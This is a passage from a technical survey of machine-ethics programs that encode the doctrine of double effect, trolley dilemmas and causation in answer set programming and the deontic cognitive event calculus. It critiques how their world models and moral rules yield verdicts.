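The program divides each track into numbered sections. With names shortened, the starting facts are:

```
initially(on(train, main(0))).     initially(alive(G)).
initially(on(group1, main(4))).    persons(group1, 5).
initially(on(group2, side(3))).    persons(group2, 1).
initially(on(group3, bridge)).     persons(group3, 1).
```

Two kinds of event change these facts: actions, which occur only if the agent chooses them, and automatic events, which occur by themselves once their preconditions hold.

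| Event | Kind | Preconditions | Effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| `push(G, B)` | action | G is on the bridge | G is on section B |
| `switch` | action | the train is on `main(0)` | the train leaves `main(0)` and is on `side(0)` |
| `run(B)` | automatic | the train is on section B | the train is on the next section of the same track |
| `crash(G, B)` | automatic | the train and G are both on section B | G is no longer alive, and the train is no longer on B |

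People stay where they are by inertia. The train's position lasts for only one time step, so the train moves on only if a `run` event puts it on the next section. When it reaches a section with people on it, running on and crashing are both possible, and a priority settles which occurs:

```
occurs(E, T) :- automatic(E), possible(E, T), not overtaken(E, T).
overtaken(E1, T) :- possible(E1, T), possible(E2, T), priority(E2, E1).
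priority(crash(G, B), run(B)).
```

The crash takes precedence over the run, so the train stops.

These rules encode several assumptions about how the world works. A push always succeeds, and the person lands on whichever section of track the programmer names, here `main(2)`. No rule removes the pushed person from the bridge, so inertia leaves them on both the bridge and the track. This affects neither verdict, but if a programmer later added a collapsing bridge, the pushed man would still be on it. Any crash stops the train, whatever the victim weighs, so a small child on `main(2)` would save the five just as a heavy man would.

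### Consequences and prevented events

To apply double effect, the program has to establish what an action causes. On a simple counterfactual definition, one event causes another if the second would not have happened without the first. Berreby and colleagues reject this because of a standard example in which Suzy breaks a bottle with a rock while Billy stands ready to throw his own rock if she doesn't. The bottle would have broken without Suzy's throw, yet Suzy broke it. Their program instead follows the links between effects and preconditions:

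```
consequence(Event, Fact) :- occurs(Event, T), holds(Fact, T+1), effect(Event, Fact).
consequence(Fact, Event) :- holds(Fact, T), occurs(Event, T), precondition(Fact, Event).
consequence(X, Z) :- consequence(X, Y), consequence(Y, Z).
```

An event leads to the facts it brings about, and a fact leads to the events that required it. Pushing the man puts him on `main(2)`, and the crash there requires someone on `main(2)`, so the crash is a consequence of the push.

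Saving people means that something does not happen, which requires a separate definition. One event prevents another if three conditions hold:

1. It ends a fact that the other event needs, either directly or through a chain of later events.
2. The other event's remaining preconditions hold.
3. The other event does not occur.

For example, the crash with the pushed man on `main(2)` ends the train's presence there. The train would otherwise have run to `main(3)` and then to `main(4)`, where the five are standing. The five are in place and no crash with them occurs, so the program derives that the crash with the pushed man prevented one. Berreby and colleagues preferred following links to simulating the story with and without the action, because comparing the results would require further processing of separate answer sets.

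### The double-effect rules

An event is undesirable if it ends a right and desirable if it brings one about. The programmer has to list being alive as a right, which makes every crash undesirable. Neither pushing nor switching affects a right directly, so both are indifferent in themselves and meet the first condition of double effect.

Berreby and colleagues combine the conditions on means and intention, because they treat using an event as a means as equivalent to intending it. Of their four rules for this, the trolley cases need the following one, shown here without its time arguments:

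```
impermissible(A) :- consequence(A, E1), prevents(E1, E2),
                    undesirable(E1), undesirable(E2).
```

An action is impermissible if it causes a bad event that prevents another bad event.

For proportionality, they print a rule that compares a harm with a benefit when the action causes both. They add that three more rules cover the combinations with prevention, but they don't print them. The switch case needs one of these, which must look roughly like this:

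```
impermissible(A) :- consequence(A, E1), prevents(A, E2),
                    undesirable(E1), undesirable(E2),
                    weight(E1, N1), weight(E2, N2), N1 > N2.
```

The weight of a crash is the number of people in the group it hits. The program makes the agent choose exactly one of the two actions at time 0, and an integrity constraint discards any answer set in which the chosen action is impermissible.

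Because the program combines means and intention, it has no description of what the agent wants. Someone who throws the switch out of hatred for the person on the side track gets the same verdict as someone who regrets the death. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord, in *On Automating the Doctrine of Double Effect*, object more broadly that the program's logic is extensional. In an extensional logic, replacing one description of a thing with another description of the same thing never changes whether a statement is true. This doesn't hold for beliefs and intentions, since an agent may intend to hit the man on the bridge without intending to hit his own brother, even if they are the same person. Berreby and colleagues avoid the problem by leaving intentions out, and say they need to explore ways of expressing them.

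Checking the four means rules by hand also shows that two of them can never apply. These two cover an agent who achieves a good result by preventing some other good event. Both require that the prevented event not happen, but also that it cause or prevent something else, which the definitions allow only for events that happen. The program therefore has no working test for depriving someone of a benefit as a means of helping others.

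### The two traces

Berreby and colleagues print what the program derived for each action:

| Time | Agent throws the switch | Agent pushes the man |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | train switches to `side(0)` and also runs to `main(1)` | man lands on `main(2)`; train runs to `main(1)` |
| 1 | train runs to `side(1)` | train runs to `main(2)` |
| 2 | train runs to `side(2)` | crash kills the man and stops the train |
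| 3 | train runs to `side(3)` | |
| 4 | crash kills the one person and stops the train | |

In the push trace, the crash with the man is a consequence of the push and prevents the crash with the five. Both crashes are undesirable, so the means rule makes pushing impermissible.

In the switch trace, throwing the switch prevents the crash with the five people by taking the train off `main(0)`. The crash on the side track happens later and prevents nothing, because no link leads from `side(3)` to the main track, so the means rule does not apply. The proportionality rule does not apply either, because the action causes a crash that kills one person and prevents a crash that would have killed five. In the program's only answer set, the agent throws the switch.

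In the switch trace, throwing the switch and running on both occur at time 0, because both require the train to be on `main(0)`. At time 1 the train is therefore on both `side(0)` and `main(1)`. The trace then lists the run from `main(1)` as overtaken, so the train gets no further along the main track. But the only printed priority puts a crash above a run, and there is nobody on `main(1)` to crash into. The code that produced the trace must have contained another priority, presumably one that puts running on the side track above running on the main track.

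Under the printed rules, without the missing line, the train continues along both tracks and kills the five and the one at time 4. Switching is still permissible, because the rules on means and proportionality apply only to actions that also do some good, and switching now prevents nothing. The tests that follow assume the extra priority.

### Whether the world model is free of ethics

The lower layer contains no label like ACORDA's `i_kill`, and the same facts and effect rules lead to opposite verdicts on pushing and switching. Both features support the claim that the layer is "ethics-free". In *A Declarative Modular Framework for Representing and Applying Ethical Principles*, Berreby, Bourgne and Ganascia (2017) repeat the claim for the models of action and causation in their later framework.

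The lower layer contains no moral words, but it is not morally neutral. Berreby and colleagues explain that they put people into numbered groups because the proportionality condition has to compare numbers. They therefore designed part of the description around the moral rule that would use it.

Another choice is whether a death is an effect of the action or of a later event. *Action Languages Based Actual Causality for Computational Ethics* (Sarmiento, Inoue and colleagues, 2022), which comes partly from the same laboratory, criticises two other projects for making the death a direct effect of pulling the lever. This makes pulling the lever bad in itself, as if the agent had shot the person. The paper recommends encoding how the agent's actions affect the trolley's movement and deriving the deaths from that movement, as the 2015 program does.

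A test by hand confirms that the verdict depends heavily on this choice. Suppose the programmer adds `effect(switch, neg(alive(group2)))`, which makes the one person's death a direct effect of the switch. Switching now ends a right, so it fails the first condition of double effect and becomes impermissible. (The printed rule for that condition omits a time argument, which must be restored for the rule to have any effect.) Adding this one line to the "ethics-free" layer reverses the verdict, even though the moral rules are unchanged and the same person dies.

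Omitting an effect can matter just as much. Pushing is morally indifferent in this program because its only listed effect is a change of position. If the programmer followed Thomson and also listed the infringement of a right, pushing would be impermissible in itself.

The program also judges a type of event regardless of the circumstances. A crash is undesirable because the effect rule defines it as ending a life, and no rule checks whether the victim was alive beforehand. Working through the rules by hand shows that pushing a dead body in front of the train is as impermissible as pushing a living man.

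### The three changes

This program can handle an empty side track, which the first ACORDA bystander program could not. With `initially(on(group2, side(3)))` deleted, a train diverted to the side track hits no one. Throwing the switch still prevents the crash with the five, so it is permissible, and the program selects it without the programmer having to state that zero people die.

To put six people on the side track, the programmer changes `persons(group2, 1)` to `persons(group2, 6)`. Switching then causes a crash that kills six and prevents one that would have killed five, so it is impermissible. Berreby and colleagues report a similar result when they swap the numbers on the two tracks. With five people on each track, switching is permissible, which fits their version of double effect.

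The loop needs one more effect:

```
effect(run(side(3)), on(train, main(4))).
```

A train that runs on from `side(3)` now reaches the section where the five are standing. If the agent throws the switch, the train hits the one person on `side(3)` and stops. But a chain of links leads from the train's presence on `side(3)` to the crash with the five, and the crash with the one person breaks that chain. The program derives that hitting the one person prevented the crash with the five, so the means rule makes switching impermissible. If the one person is absent, the train comes round and kills the five, so the program also answers Thomson's question correctly.

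This result counts strongly in favour of the design, because the programmer added only a fact about the track, without mentioning means, intentions or killing, and the program derived that the death had become a means. ACORDA's loop program needed the `i_kill` label to reach the same verdict.

Strict double effect requires this verdict, although the survey majorities disagreed with it. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018), in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*, note that people typically judge the loop less permissible than the plain switch. The program gets the direction of that difference right but can express it only as a change from permissible to impermissible. Berreby and colleagues list Kamm's doctrine of triple effect, which would allow switching in the loop, among the theories they could study once the program represents intentions.

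With six people on the side track, and again in the loop, both actions are impermissible. The agent has to choose one of them, so no answer set remains. The options do not include doing nothing, the obvious alternative.

Deleting the five people from the main track causes a worse failure. Nobody is in danger until the agent acts, and pushing and switching each kill someone for no reason. Working through the program by hand shows that it permits both. The agent has to do one or the other, so the program produces two answer sets, one for each action. Neither crash prevents anything, so the rules on means and proportionality have no good effect to compare with the death. Berreby and colleagues describe double effect as an exception to a general prohibition on actions with bad consequences, but they encoded only the exception.

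In *Event-Based and Scenario-Based Causality for Computational Ethics*, Berreby, Bourgne and Ganascia (2018) allow the agent to do nothing and treat omissions as events. An omission has the opposite causal effects to the corresponding action. Not throwing the switch therefore counts as keeping the train on the main track, so the deaths of the five can be traced to the agent's decision.

### Groups compared in pairs

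The proportionality rule compares one crash with one other crash. It never adds up the deaths, so the verdict depends on how the programmer divides people into groups. Working through four cases by hand gives these results:

| People on `side(3)` | People on `main(4)` | Killed by switching | Saved by switching | Verdict on switching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| one group of six | one group of five | 6 | 5 | impermissible |
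| two groups of three | one group of five | 6 | 5 | permissible |
| one group of two | one group of five | 2 | 5 | permissible |
| one group of two | a group of four and a group of one | 2 | 5 | impermissible |

In the second row, each crash kills three people, fewer than five, so neither comparison forbids switching. In the last row, the rule compares the two deaths with the single person in the smaller group and forbids switching, although switching would save five people in all. The program would need a rule that adds up the harms on each side before comparing them.

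The second row depends on the train hitting both groups at the same time. Berreby and colleagues say that at most one automatic event can occur at each time point, but the printed rules enforce this only where there is a priority between events. If the programmer adds a priority that ranks the crash with the first group above the crash with the second, the train kills three people and stops, sparing three others on the same section. The program now forbids switching, because the first crash "prevented" the second and therefore counts as a means. Double effect would also forbid switching if all six people died, but here only three die, and saving the other three was not part of the agent's purpose.

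### When one death counts as preventing another

The same problem appears in the ordinary switch case if a second person is further along the side track, on `side(5)`. That person is safe if the agent does nothing. If the agent throws the switch, the train hits the first person, on `side(3)`, and stops before reaching the second. Tracing the rules by hand shows that the program counts the first crash as preventing a crash with the second person, and so forbids switching. But the agent is not using the first person to save the five, and the switch is what put the second person in danger. The means rule checks whether a harm prevented another harm, when it should check whether the harm helped bring about the good result meant to justify the action.

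The program has a different fault when a person stands on `main(6)`, beyond the five. Without the agent, the train would hit the five on `main(4)` and stop before reaching `main(6)`. If the agent throws the switch, however, the program derives that this saved both the five and the person behind them. Its definition of prevention checks that this person was on the track, but not whether the train would have got that far. With two people on the side track, the program then forbids killing two to save five, because its pairwise comparison compares the two deaths with the saving of one person who was never in danger.

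Berreby and colleagues say that the second condition in their definition guarantees that a prevented event would otherwise have happened. This case is a counterexample, and it supports an objection by Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner. They argue that the program's version of the event calculus cannot express counterfactuals and therefore probably cannot capture the causal questions that matter for moral responsibility. They instead represent a situation as equations, change the value of one variable and recalculate the others. But their model of the switch case has only two equations: the five die if the agent does not pull the lever, and the one dies if the agent does. Counterfactual questions are easy to answer with this model because the programmer has supplied the outcomes that the 2015 program derives from the movement of the train.

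The definition of prevention can also give the wrong result because of an event's timing. Its second condition fails if any of the other preconditions is missing at any time, even before the train has moved. If the five step onto `main(4)` one time step after the start, they are not on the track at time 0, so the program does not count the crash with the pushed man as preventing a crash with them. His death then no longer counts as a means, and pushing him becomes permissible.

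The 2018 version corrects this by considering only times after the preventing event. It also adds times to the links between causes and effects and requires each cause to come before its effect. It describes causation based only on such links as "blind" to context, and adds a test that reruns the story with the agent's decision reversed. Applied by hand, this test correctly shows that the switch did not save the person on `main(6)`, since the train would not have reached them in either version. But the test applies only to the agent's actions and omissions, so it does not cover a crash. With a person on `side(5)`, the first death on the side track would therefore still look like a means.

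Following links has one advantage over Pereira and Saptawijaya's counterfactual test. In their example of a joint terror bombing by two countries, the programmer has to know to block both sets of deaths at once. Under the definition of consequence that Berreby and colleagues use, each set of deaths leads to the enemy's fear and counts as a means, whatever the other country does.

That approach can misclassify the death of the man in front of the rock. Suppose the programmer adds a rock to the man's section of the loop, and an event in which hitting the rock stops the train. If the train hits the man and the rock at once, each collision breaks the chain that leads to the five, so the program counts the man's death as a means and forbids switching. The counterfactual test correctly classifies his death as a side effect.

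Sarmiento and colleagues call such cases overdetermined, because two or more causes are each enough to produce the result. They say that none of the earlier programs could handle these cases, partly because the programs excluded simultaneous events.

The Paris laboratory has since used a different model of causation. In *Formalizing the Moral Evaluation of Speech Acts*, Icard, Bourgne and colleagues (2026) judge what a prisoner should tell interrogators who are looking for a comrade. The prisoner can answer, stay silent or, in some circumstances, try to escape. Icard and colleagues derive the consequences from causal rules inspired by structural equations, an approach that Berreby and colleagues had criticised in 2015 for failing to distinguish actions from omissions. They share the 2015 program's aim of a general encoding that can be adapted to a new moral situation by changing its parameters,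 without adding rules.

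## 2017 to 2022: adding theories of the good to the world model

The 2015 program could apply only one moral principle, double effect. In 2017 Berreby and colleagues combined a similar world model with eight principles, so that a user could change the principle, or the account of what is good, without changing the description of the situation. They aimed to "displace the burden of moral reasoning from the programmer to the program itself".

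### Four models and what passes between them

The framework consists of four logic programs that run in sequence:

| Part | What the programmer writes for each case | What it receives | What it passes on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action model | starting facts, events, preconditions and effects | the actions to try out | a record of what happens at each time |
| Causal model | nothing | that record, with the preconditions and effects | a list of which events lead to which |
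| Theory of the good | rights or values, how events affect them, and weights | the events | a score for each event |
| Theory of the right | aims, or general rules that actions fall under, if the principle needs them | the causal links and usually the scores | a verdict on each action under each principle |

The program simulates each action separately from the same starting situation, so it can compare the actions under a principle such as act utilitarianism. The 2015 program could not do this because it put each action in a separate answer set. To apply a ban on killing, the program needs only the causal links, not the scores.

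Stating the moral assumptions in theories of the good and the right lets a reader find them, but the programmer still has to supply them.

### Three treatments for one disease

The paper's example is a doctor who must choose between three experimental treatments and simulates each one on 100 patients. With one treatment, Gamma, 30 of the 50 cured patients survive only because each receives an organ from one of the 30 who died.

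| Treatment | Cured | Died | Unchanged | Score for helpfulness | Score for the right to life |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpha | 15 | 20 | 65 | −5 | 60 |
| Beta | 30 | 25 | 45 | 5 | 50 |
| Gamma | 50 | 30 | 20 | 20 | 40 |

Berreby and colleagues ran the example with two theories of the good. In the first, the doctor values helpfulness, which curing displays and killing negates, so the score is the number cured minus the number killed. In the second, what matters is respect for the right to life. The paper doesn't print scores for the second theory. Those in the table come from working through its rules by hand, and they fit the published verdicts:

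| Principle | Permissible if good means helpfulness | Permissible if good means respecting the right to life |
|---|---|---|
| No purely harmful actions | all three | all three |
| Least bad worst consequence | Alpha | Alpha |
| Benefits at least equal costs | Beta, Gamma | all three |
| Act utilitarianism | Gamma | Alpha |
| Rule utilitarianism | all three | all three |
| Code of conduct against killing | none | none |
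| Kant's ban on using people merely as means | none | none |
| Double effect | Beta | Alpha, Beta |

Act utilitarianism selects Gamma under one theory of the good and Alpha under the other, although the patients' fates are the same. The modular design was meant to make the reason for such a difference easy to see, and here it is visible in a few lines of code.

Other verdicts depend on less obvious choices. Rule utilitarianism judges an action by the total score of all the actions that fall under the same general rule. The programmer put all three treatments under "uncertain cures", whose total for helpfulness is 20, so the principle permits even Alpha. In a 2018 version of the example, the programmer grouped the treatments by whether anyone had tested them on animals. Alpha was then alone in its group, with a score of −5, so the same principle forbade it.

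The Kantian rule forbids any action that affects people in a way the agent isn't aiming at. When applied by hand, it forbids a treatment that cures 99 patients and leaves one unchanged, because the doctor did not aim to leave anyone unchanged. It forbids the treatment even though nobody uses that patient as a means to anything.

### Events that are good by default

The right-to-life scores come from two rules, slightly shortened here:

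```
bad(E, N, R)  :- involves(E, N), effect(E, neg(R)), right(R).
good(E, N, R) :- involves(E, N), not effect(E, neg(R)), right(R).
```

The framework counts an event as good with respect to a right unless the programmer has listed the event as negating that right, in which case it is bad. It then multiplies the number of people involved by a weight for those people and a weight for the right, both of which are 1 in this example. Alpha therefore scores 15 points for the patients it cures, 65 for those it leaves ill and −20 for those it kills, for a total of 60.

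Because the `not` in the second rule is negation as failure, a harm that the programmer forgot to list counts as a benefit. Suppose the programmer leaves out the line saying that killing negates the right to life. In a hand calculation, Alpha's 20 deaths now contribute 20 × 1 × 1 = 20 points instead of −20. All three treatments score 100, and act utilitarianism permits any of them. Double effect now permits Gamma too, since the deaths that supply the organs no longer count as bad. The principle of the least bad consequence permits only Beta. It rejects Alpha because Alpha's lowest-scoring consequence is now curing 15 people.

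Similar omissions are plausible in a longer encoding, even though a programmer is unlikely to forget that killing ends lives. A fourth treatment, Delta, might cure 10 patients, leave 40 unchanged and cause a fatal relapse in the other 50. If the programmer adds an event for the relapse and records that it involves 50 people, but forgets to list that it negates the right to life, the relapse adds 50 points instead of subtracting them. Delta then scores 100 instead of 10 + 40 − 50 = 0, and act utilitarianism selects it over Alpha, Beta and Gamma. Delta is also the only treatment that passes the code of conduct, because that rule checks for an event named `kill`.

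The same paper's rule for values is safer. It treats an event that displays neither a value nor its negation as neutral, so a harm that someone forgot to encode counts as neither good nor bad.

### The argument from excluded middle

Berreby and colleagues defend the rule for rights by saying that no event involving people is neutral towards a right, because each event "either negates a particular right or it does not". This principle of excluded middle, as they call it, is logically true of every event, but the rule needs two further assumptions. The first is that the list of effects is complete. Otherwise the program cannot infer from a missing entry that an event leaves a right intact. The second is that leaving a right intact is a positive good. Logic does not establish this second assumption, for which they rely on Robert Nozick's "utilitarianism of rights", where the good to maximise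 consists in rights not being violated.

Even if both assumptions hold, the scores are reliable only for some purposes. In the medical case, each patient takes part in exactly one scored event under each treatment, so the score is always 100 minus twice the number of deaths. Ranking treatments by score is therefore the same as ranking them by fewest deaths, which is a reasonable way to apply a right to life.

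The ranking becomes unreliable if one option involves people in more events than another. Suppose Gamma's protocol includes weighing all 100 patients, and the programmer encodes this as an event. Weighing someone doesn't negate the right to life, so it adds 100 points under the printed rules. Gamma then scores 140, and act utilitarianism selects the treatment with the most deaths.

Comparing a score with zero is unreliable even when there are no extra events and the encoding lists every effect correctly. For example, a poison that kills 49 of 100 patients and cures nobody scores 51 − 49 = 2 (survivors minus deaths). Working through the rules by hand shows that giving this poison passes the test of benefits against costs, the ban on purely harmful actions, and double effect.

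### The revised rule

*Cadre déclaratif modulaire d’évaluation d’actions selon différents principes éthiques* (2018), an extended French version of the paper, replaces the rule, stating that not violating a right is not enough to make an event good. Each right now protects particular fluents, such as a person being alive. An event is bad if it ends a protected state, good if it restores one, and scores zero if it does neither. Preventing a bad event also counts in an action's favour. Weighing patients therefore no longer adds to the score, and the poison scores −49.

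The revision reduces the effect of forgetting a harm but doesn't eliminate it. In a hand calculation that counts only the right to life, the new rule gives Alpha −20, Beta −25 and Gamma −30. Delta should score −50, but if the programmer forgets that the relapse is fatal, it scores 0, so act utilitarianism still selects it.

The French version also contains a trolley case, with five people on the main track, two on the side track and one on the bridge. Act utilitarianism selects pushing, because it costs one life rather than two, while double effect permits only switching. The encoding corrects several faults of the 2015 program:

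- The pushed man leaves the bridge.
- The agent's action takes priority over the train's movement, so the train no longer ends up on both tracks.
- The program adds up all the deaths on each side instead of comparing groups in pairs.

With two groups of three on the side track, switching therefore scores 5 − 6 = −1, and double effect should forbid it. (In print, the double-effect rule refers to this comparison by the wrong name and would never apply it. The published verdict against Alpha shows that the code Berreby and colleagues ran did apply it.)

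### Causes, and what would have happened otherwise

Every score for an action depends on which events the program attributes to it. In the 2017 causal model, an event leads to whatever its effects make possible, including other people's actions. Berreby and colleagues' 2018 paper on causality distinguishes causing an event from enabling someone's choice. If John tells Pat where Sam is and Pat harms Sam, Pat causes the harm, while John only enables Pat's action. The paper also distinguishes preventing an automatic event from excluding a choice by removing something the choice required.

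These four relations are event-based, meaning that the program reads them off the preconditions and effects in a single story. The paper adds four scenario-based tests, which compare that story with others in which agents choose differently. In one of its examples, Paul finds an injured driver in a wrecked car, gives first aid, takes the driver to safety and calls for help. The driver recovers fully. Without the call the driver would have recovered only partly, but muscle rehabilitation would then have been possible and could have completed the recovery. Applying the tests to Paul's call by hand gives these results:

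| Test | Question about the call | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual validity | If only the call is removed, does the full recovery disappear? | Yes, since nobody chooses rehabilitation by default |
| Cruciality | Was the call the only way to a full recovery? | No, rehabilitation was another |
| Extrinsic necessity | Without the call, would the driver have recovered fully whatever anyone chose? | No |
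| Elicited necessity | After the call, was a full recovery unavoidable? | Yes, in every scenario that includes it |

According to Berreby and colleagues, cruciality tends to increase an agent's responsibility for an outcome, and extrinsic necessity tends to reduce it. But the program can compare only scenarios built from the actions in its encoding. If the programmer forgets to include rehabilitation, the call becomes the only encoded way to a full recovery, so the program labels it crucial and Paul gets more credit.

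### What the soundness and completeness proof covers

Berreby and colleagues left overdetermined cases, such as a train hitting a man and a rock at once, to future work. In 2022, Sarmiento and colleagues addressed these cases with a definition of causation based on the legal scholar Richard Wright's NESS ("necessary element of a sufficient set") test. Under this test, a condition is a cause if it was a necessary member of some set of actual conditions that together were enough to produce the result.

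Their main example is a village that takes its drinking water from a river. Upstream, one factory makes loudspeakers and another makes life-saving medicines. The medicine factory normally treats its wastewater, but its treatment plant has broken down. With times left out, the encoding amounts to this:

```
discharge :- speaker_waste.
discharge :- medicine_waste, treatment_broken.
polluted :- discharge.
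no_water :- polluted.
```

Both factories start production at the same moment, and the village loses its water. A simple counterfactual test finds that neither factory caused this, because the other would have polluted the river anyway. The NESS definition finds that both did. It works backwards from the result:

1. Find a smallest set of facts that was enough to make the result true.
2. For each fact, find the event that made it true, provided that it stayed true until the result.
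3. If that event was automatic, ask what triggered it and repeat.

The village has no water because the discharge made the drinking-water plant fail. Either the speaker waste alone or the medicine waste together with the broken treatment plant was enough to cause the discharge, so both factories are causes. If the medicine factory starts a few hours later, only the speaker factory is a cause, because the river is already polluted and the second discharge changes nothing.

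Sarmiento and colleagues translated the definition into an answer set program and proved that the translation is sound and complete, meaning that the program finds only causes that satisfy the definition, and finds all of them. The proof covers any scenario encoded in their language, with a technical restriction on how the programmer writes compound conditions. This is a much stronger guarantee than running examples and seeing whether the answers looked right, which was the only check available for the earlier trolley programs. The definitions printed in 2015 had faults that such a proof might have exposed.

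But the theorems start from an encoding that someone has already written. It contains the events, their preconditions, triggers and effects, the fluents, the starting facts, the priorities and the time points. The proof compares two ways of finding causes within that encoding, and neither checks whether the encoding matches the situation it describes.

If the programmer omits `treatment_broken`, the program treats it as false, because another rule makes every unlisted starting fact false. The medicine waste is then no longer enough for a discharge, and the program reports the speaker factory as the only cause. That result is sound and complete for the encoding, although in the story both factories are to blame. The proof also wouldn't reveal a wrongly encoded effect. If each factory's waste polluted the river only halfway to the danger level, the rules above would still treat either one as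 enough.

Sarmiento and colleagues recognise that describing the problem is as hard as formalising the moral principle. They imagine a program that judges whether to make a vaccine compulsory. Its judgment should change if many people are allergic to the vaccine, and change radically if most of those people belong to one gender or ethnic group. They say existing programs are limited mainly because they can't derive complex causal links. A program that could do this would be able to work out what the vaccine does to people with allergies, but someone would still have to tell it that the allergies exist.

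The proof also does not show that the definition is right, and a program that matches its definition perfectly still inherits any mistake in it. *Moral Responsibility for AI Systems* (2023) criticizes as problematic a version of the NESS definition written for variables and equations. Under that version, an assassin who does not shoot can count as a cause of the victim's death, because the absence of the first bullet lets a second assassin's bullet strike. The paper considers a stricter definition, which requires that some alternative to the cause would not have led to the same outcome by the same causal path or part of it. The objection does not automatically apply to Sarmiento and colleagues' version, which treats events rather than the values of variables as causes.

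### Work since 2023

Members of the group have kept working on causation and on the theory of the good. *Integrating Temporality and Causality into Acyclic Argumentation Frameworks using a Transition System* (2023) applies the 2022 definition to argumentation frameworks, which represent a debate as a network of arguments that attack one another. In an invited talk, *Éthique et causalité*, Bourgne (2023) presented the modular framework again alongside the work on causes. More recently, FMSH's conference programme *Parisation* lists a talk by Bourgne on formalising overdetermination, the problem posed by the two factories.

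Gauvain Bourgne's staff page at LIP6 lists a doctoral thesis by Guillaume Gervois on how to qualify and quantify good and bad in a model of ethical reasoning. It also lists a 2023 workshop paper by Taheri, Bourgne and Ganascia on integrating the values of responsible AI into ethical decision-making.

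## From 2017: proving double effect in the deontic cognitive event calculus

Double effect depends partly on what an agent intends, but neither Pereira and Saptawijaya nor Berreby and colleagues used a logic with operators for states of mind. In *On Automating the Doctrine of Double Effect*, Naveen Sundar Govindarajulu and Selmer Bringsjord of Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute used the deontic cognitive event calculus (DCEC) instead of logic programming. DCEC uses the event calculus to describe trolleys and deaths, and adds operators for attitudes such as belief and intention. A theorem prover then searches for proofs that an action meets the conditions of the doctrine.

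### The owner of the knife

Govindarajulu and Bringsjord's main objection to logic programming is that an extensional logic treats two names for the same thing as interchangeable. They use a murder case to show how this goes wrong for knowledge:

1. An agent knows that the killer is the owner of the knife.
2. The agent does not know that Moe is the killer.
3. Moe is the owner of the knife.

All three statements can be true together. But if "knows" is an ordinary predicate, the third statement allows "Moe" to replace "the owner of the knife" in the first. It then follows that the agent knows that Moe is the killer, which contradicts the second statement.

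Their theorem prover, ShadowProver, prevents this with a technique called shadowing. Before it calls an ordinary first-order prover, it replaces every statement about knowledge, belief or intention with a single opaque symbol. The first statement above becomes something like `p` and the second "not `q`", so the first-order prover can no longer substitute Moe for the owner of the knife in either. ShadowProver then applies the special rules for knowledge and belief, and alternates between the two steps.

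The example is a good reason not to add knowledge to a logic program as one more predicate. The earlier trolley programs have no such predicate, so they cannot produce this contradiction. But they cannot distinguish agents who do the same thing with different intentions. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord imagine two self-driving cars, each of which must hit either a human or a dog. Both have the same options and utilities, and both hit the dog, but the second car has learned to like killing dogs and intends to kill this one. Double effect permits only the first car's action, and DCEC can express the difference.

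### Beliefs, duties and the five conditions

Each operator in DCEC takes an agent and a time. In the notation used here, `believes(A, T, P)` means that agent A believes at time T that P, and `knows` and `intends` work the same way. The obligation operator also takes a situation, so `ought(A, T, S, P)` means that A ought at time T to bring about P in situation S. Simpler logics of obligation omit the situation, which leads to well-known contradictions.

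The rules of proof for an operator give it its meaning. One rule makes whatever an agent knows true, and another makes agents believe everything that follows from their beliefs. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord accept that people are not like this, and compare these idealised agents to organisations that deliberate. The most important rule for the trolley cases turns duties into intentions:

```
intends(A, T, P) :- believes(A, T, S), believes(A, T, ought(A, T, S, P)),
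                    ought(A, T, S, P).
```

If an agent has a duty in its situation, and believes that it is in that situation and has that duty, then it intends to fulfil the duty.

The doctrine itself becomes five formal tests, which an action must all pass:

| Test | Requirement | What establishes it |
|---|---|---|
| F1 | The action is not forbidden | No proof of a prohibition |
| F2 | Its net utility exceeds a threshold | A calculation |
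| F3a | The agent intends at least one good effect | A proof of such an intention |
| F3b | The agent intends no bad effect | No proof of such an intention |
| F4 | No bad effect is a means to a good one | A test that deletes the victim from the description |

Govindarajulu and Bringsjord also describe a further condition, that the agent would rather not be in the situation and cannot avoid the action. They left it out of the formal version because it requires counterfactual reasoning that is hard to compute. As a result, none of the tests compares an action with its alternatives. Suppose the agent could also ring a bell that gets everyone off the tracks. In a check by hand, throwing the switch still passes every test, even though it kills someone unnecessarily.

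### Two simulations and their arithmetic

The two simulated cases are the switch and the footbridge from Hauser and colleagues' survey, with two people in danger instead of five. The trolley starts on track 1 and moves one position per time step. The people in danger, P1 and P2, are at positions 4 and 5. In the switch case, the agent can divert the trolley from position 3 to the start of track 2, which has a third person, P3, at position 3. In the footbridge case, the agent can push P3 onto position 3 of track 1, which kills P3 and stops the trolley.

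| | Switch | Push |
|---|---|---|
| Formulas in the description | 39 | 38 |
| Time to simulate events without the action | 0.591 s | 0.602 s |
| Time to simulate events with the action | 1.116 s | 0.801 s |
| Time to check F4 | 0.49 s | 0.055 s |
| Result of F4 | passes | fails |

Checking F1, F3a and F3b took another 0.57 seconds for both cases combined. Both actions pass those three tests and F2, so F4 alone makes switching permissible and pushing impermissible. F4 contains no reference to anyone's beliefs or intentions, so these two verdicts are not evidence that double effect needs a logic of mental states, although the case of the dog-killing car is.

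For F2, the programmer assigns a utility of −1 to each person's being dead and 0 to everything else, and sets the threshold at 0.5. The formula adds the utilities of the fluents the action starts, subtracts the utilities of those it ends, and sums the result over every time step up to a chosen horizon.

Switching starts the fluent of P3 being dead, which contributes −1. The action passes only if the two prevented deaths count as fluents that it ends. Each time step then scores −1 − (−1 − 1) = 1, and pushing gives the same score. But P1 and P2 are not dead when the agent acts, and in the event calculus an action ordinarily ends only a fluent that already holds. If F2 counted only such endings, both actions would score −1 per step and fail. The program must therefore count prevented deaths in some other way, perhaps by comparing the simulations with and without the action.

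With one person on each track, the sum is 0 and switching fails. This is why Govindarajulu and Bringsjord say that the exact number of people in danger does not matter as long as it is greater than one. Three people on track 2 would give −3 + 2 = −1, so switching would also fail. F2 adds up all the deaths, so it avoids the errors that comparing groups in pairs caused in Berreby and colleagues' 2015 program.

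Govindarajulu and Bringsjord say that a longer horizon makes the doctrine stronger, and F3b and F4 do then cover more times. But a longer horizon can also make F2 easier to pass, because benefits accumulate. An action worth 0.1 at each step scores 0.5 over five steps and fails, but 0.6 over six and passes.

### The duty to save two people

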